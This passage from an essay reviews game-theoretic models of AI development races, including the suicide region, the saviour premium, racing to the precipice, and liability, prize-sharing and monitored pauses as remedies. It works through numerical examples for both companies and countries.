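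Deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds 12.2. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region", where each player deploys despite expecting a loss. If the catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, the players would still deploy at 1.1, but they would expect a loss until *V* reached 112. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back survives as long as its enemy also holds back, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both less willing to strike.

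The crucial assumption is that waiting does not lower the risk. In the two-developer game, a second racer raises the chance of ruin from 15% to 20%. If the chance stayed at 15%, a developer whose rival was racing would do better to race too, at any value of *R*. But both developers going slowly would still be a stable outcome whenever *R* was above 18.5. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the rival is already racing. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first, and says that this model describes the situation before the race begins.

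Tan's argument is convincing for the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. It is much weaker for the years before that. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer with more research time, so two players would face a lower risk if both waited than if both hurried.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race erodes safety. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero.

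In a simple model of a race between two teams, one leads by 0.3, both know it, and the loser gets nothing. A team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and each increase in safety reduces its lead by the same amount. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win with a level just under 0.5, and an almost 50% chance of the prize is better than nothing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival valued the leader's success half as much as its own, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%. With no lead and nothing for the loser, the teams would undercut each other's safety until disaster was almost certain.

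*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. The leader in the example gives up so much safety because it knows exactly how close its rival is.

### When danger makes rivals cooperate

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that greater danger can make companies more careful. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady speed. They face no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, both face a hazard that could permanently end their profits.

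Suppose that two companies each have a top speed of 1 and that safety research moves at half that speed. Each unit of a company's speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profits and subtracts 1 from the growth rate of its rival's. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. With a constant hazard rate below 0.5, both therefore do better by racing than by pacing, and lasting restraint is not a stable outcome. A company that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth. With a hazard rate above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, the companies could settle on either lasting restraint or permanent racing.

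If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the two dividing lines would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies lose less by waiting for it.

A moderate hazard rate can thus be deadlier than a high one. At a rate of 0.4, the companies race forever and ruin is eventually certain, with an even chance that it happens within about 1.7 units of time. They accept this because they discount distant profits heavily. At a rate above 1, they can stay within the safe range and face no danger. But if safety research starts too far behind, even a high rate may not stop them, because safety research would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

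Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan mainly because the companies in their model can make everyone safer by slowing down, and can see and respond to each other's choices. Their *Racing to Ruin* model shows that these conditions may not be enough to prevent ruin. In it, the danger comes only from development, and a company that stops can never restart. Under one set of illustrative numbers, two companies that can each see immediately when the other stops still face a 44% to 78% chance of ruin before both have stopped. If market shares did not depend on who was ahead, the risk would be 22%.

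If companies are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until ruin can be a stable outcome for both. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be a reckless company that will never stop. Faster detection helps in the end, but at intermediate levels of trust it can make matters worse, because each company is tempted to let the other stop first.

Information about rivals can be dangerous or helpful, depending on whether companies can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and his co-authors model a single decision, in which a team that knows a rival's capability can tell how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies act continuously, so they can use the information to respond to cheating. If companies keep new models secret for six months before releasing them, and advance at half their top speed while doing safety research, a company that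 cheats by going full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. At intermediate hazard rates, pacing is stable only if the delay in detecting cheating is short enough. Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten it.

### More companies, or one that holds back

Having more companies in the race usually raises the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

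*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. The model uses the scenario behind Gan's work on risk ceilings, in which three companies at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each month of delay costs a company 0.25% of the value of its future profits. Under a common rule that slows everyone, another month of delay is worth it if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company in a race needs a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, because slowing down alone removes only a third as much danger and may also lose it the commercial prize to a rival.

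| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the companies' joint profits, without counting people who die while they wait for better medicine. But even someone with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying would see their chance of living to a safe outcome rise from 24% to 82%. If the full-speed risk were 25%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%.

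A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three slows to the jointly chosen pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, because it covers audits and safety controls but not speed. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because safer technology would encourage them to go faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

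These results do not prove that competition causes the present pace, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. The comparison with a common rule is more informative, but it assumes that the danger ends once companies have developed AI that surpasses top experts.

### The safer entrant

Wanting to avoid ruin can be a reason to join the race, despite the arguments above for staying out. Suppose a developer working alone brings a 10% risk of ruin, and a more careful competitor could reduce the total to 8% by joining. This could happen if the newcomer's AI carried a 4% risk and had a one-in-three chance of being finished first, since ⅓ × 4% + ⅔ × 10% = 8%. Someone who wants to minimize the chance of ruin should enter, but someone who follows a ban on risky acts should abstain, because their own AI might cause the disaster.

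The argument for entering is that staying out still leaves everyone facing a 10% risk, and a catastrophe would do the same harm whoever caused it. A careful developer could also show that safer methods work and press for stricter standards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments, so the argument has some support from outside the companies that benefit from it.

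Tan calls the extra motive to go first the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between a developer's own chance of building a safe AI and its rival's. If a catastrophe would cost 100 and a developer thinks its AI is 92% likely to be safe, compared with 90% for its rival's, the premium is 2. Deploying costs 1, so the developer should go first even if its AI has no commercial value. The worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more eager it should be to race, whereas fear of ruin simply failed to deter anyone when the two AIs were equally dangerous.

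The main objection is that every entrant can believe this of itself. Tan notes that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' participation by the need for a safer or more responsible developer at the frontier, but they cannot all be safer than one another. Suppose the total risk starts at 10% and five companies enter one after another, each convinced that it is cutting that risk by a fifth. If they are all right, the risk falls to 3.3%, but if each instead adds two percentage points by making the race more intense, it rises to 20%.

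A newcomer that really is safer can still do harm by making its rival hurry. In the example, the benefit disappears if the rival's risk rises from 10% to 13%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing is not in a developer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The newcomer may also become less careful once it has investors to satisfy and a lead to defend.

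The argument for entering is valid, but it depends on a comparison that developers are badly placed to make. No one can reliably tell a 4% risk from a 10% risk today. A newcomer would have a better case if independent assessors agreed that it was safer and it had made a binding promise to withdraw if that changed. Without such evidence, a ban on risky acts leaves less room for self-deception, but it sometimes requires a developer to stay out when entering would have made everyone safer.

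### The least cautious developer sets the pace

Even developers who have no interest in winning can take too much risk if each can act alone. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Tan traces to a 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues. When many people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

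Suppose that five developers all refuse to launch a system with a risk above 1%, and that the real risk of a planned system is 2%. Each makes an independent estimate and has a 20% chance of wrongly putting the risk below the limit and launching. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The group is therefore much less cautious than any one developer, even though all five sincerely follow the same strict rule.

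If at least three of the five had to agree before anyone launched, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 6%. The improvement would be smaller if they all relied on the same misleading tests, and a majority can also block a safe system. A developer that finds itself alone in wanting to launch can reduce the risk of a mistake on its own by treating the others' reluctance as evidence that its own estimate of the risk is too low. This is harder in a race, where it may suspect that the others are reluctant only because they are behind.

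### Liability and shared prizes

A penalty could discourage racing. In the two-developer game, if ruin counts only as a payoff of zero, a penalty of more than 1.85 for racing would make it stable for both developers to go slowly. A penalty above 3.1 would make going slowly the best choice whatever the rival did. Developers would have to pay the penalty in advance because no court could collect it after human extinction.

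Tan proposes a similar system, in which developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without independent safety certification. Only the first to deploy bears this cost, so it does not cancel out. To delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly, the liability would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for global ruin. In the earlier example, the required liability is 200. A liability of 10 would raise the value at which players deploy from 1.1 to only 2.2, compared with the ideal of 23.3. Liability is therefore better suited to disasters that leave someone to compensate.

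Sharing the prize looks more promising on paper. If a lone racer in the two-developer game had to split the combined payoff of 12 equally with its rival, each would get 6. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 × 6 = 5.1, less than the 6.65 from going slowly together. Going slowly while the rival raced would also be worth 5.1, more than the 4.8 from racing too. Both developers should therefore go slowly, even if they count ruin as no worse than earning nothing. A transfer of about 3.7 from the racer to its rival would be enough to produce this result.

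Companies could use a windfall clause to commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits from AI. In Tan's example, the loser would need almost 48% of the prize. Profits are fairly easy to divide, but a country that fears domination may not trust a rival to share power after winning. The winner might also be strong enough by then to break its promise.

Gan considers sharing the knowledge instead of the profits. If every company immediately published all its findings about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Secret research or delayed publication would bring back part of the race, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

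Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies require an authority able to coerce everyone, and no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko suggests a regulator that companies use voluntarily. It would help them share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. But the deals would accelerate AI. If too much of the research also made AI more capable, the regulator would increase the danger however many deals it arranged.

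### Agreements between rivals

Countries face the same dilemma, but a leading country has some room to act alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader whose rival is six months behind and makes most of its progress by copying. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the model, a one-year pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause cuts it to 27%.

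Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country develops AI that surpasses top experts. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches that level, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk. Domestic rules can also backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's simulations, a risk ceiling makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up with a highly capable system.

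A longer pause needs an agreement, and Gan uses these illustrative payoffs to find out when one could last:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One secretly races and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the cheat, 0.6 for the other |

If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other resumes development and both get 1.0. Compared with keeping to the pause, cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If inspectors have 12 months to catch a violation, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to discover one provides that chance. Each country will pay for monitoring as long as it costs less than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

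The time to respond shrinks during the pause because both countries' computing power keeps growing. A country that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but it would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The countries therefore need increasingly intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. A shared commitment to safety research extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would probably need much cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of computing power.

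Tan expects verification to work well while both sides are far from AGI, but to provoke a sprint once a country can see that its rival is about to win. That risk is a reason to combine inspections with a shared prize.

A government that puts avoiding ruin first may find agreements harder to accept. Monitoring that detects 32% of violations is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a violation would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted that violations succeed at most 5% of the time would need almost eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That monitoring would cost 6.7, far more than the agreement's value of 1.5, so the government would reject a pause that could greatly reduce the risk.

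Valuing survival highly can also weaken the threat of retaliation that deters countries from breaking an agreement. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival itself, apart from who controls AI. If both countries valued it at 5, cheating would still have a higher payoff (6.4) than a joint pause (6.1). But the victim would do better by continuing to wait (3.8) than by resuming a dangerous race (3.4). Its rival could predict this and cheat without fear of retaliation. For neither to want to cheat, both would have to value survival at more than 8.
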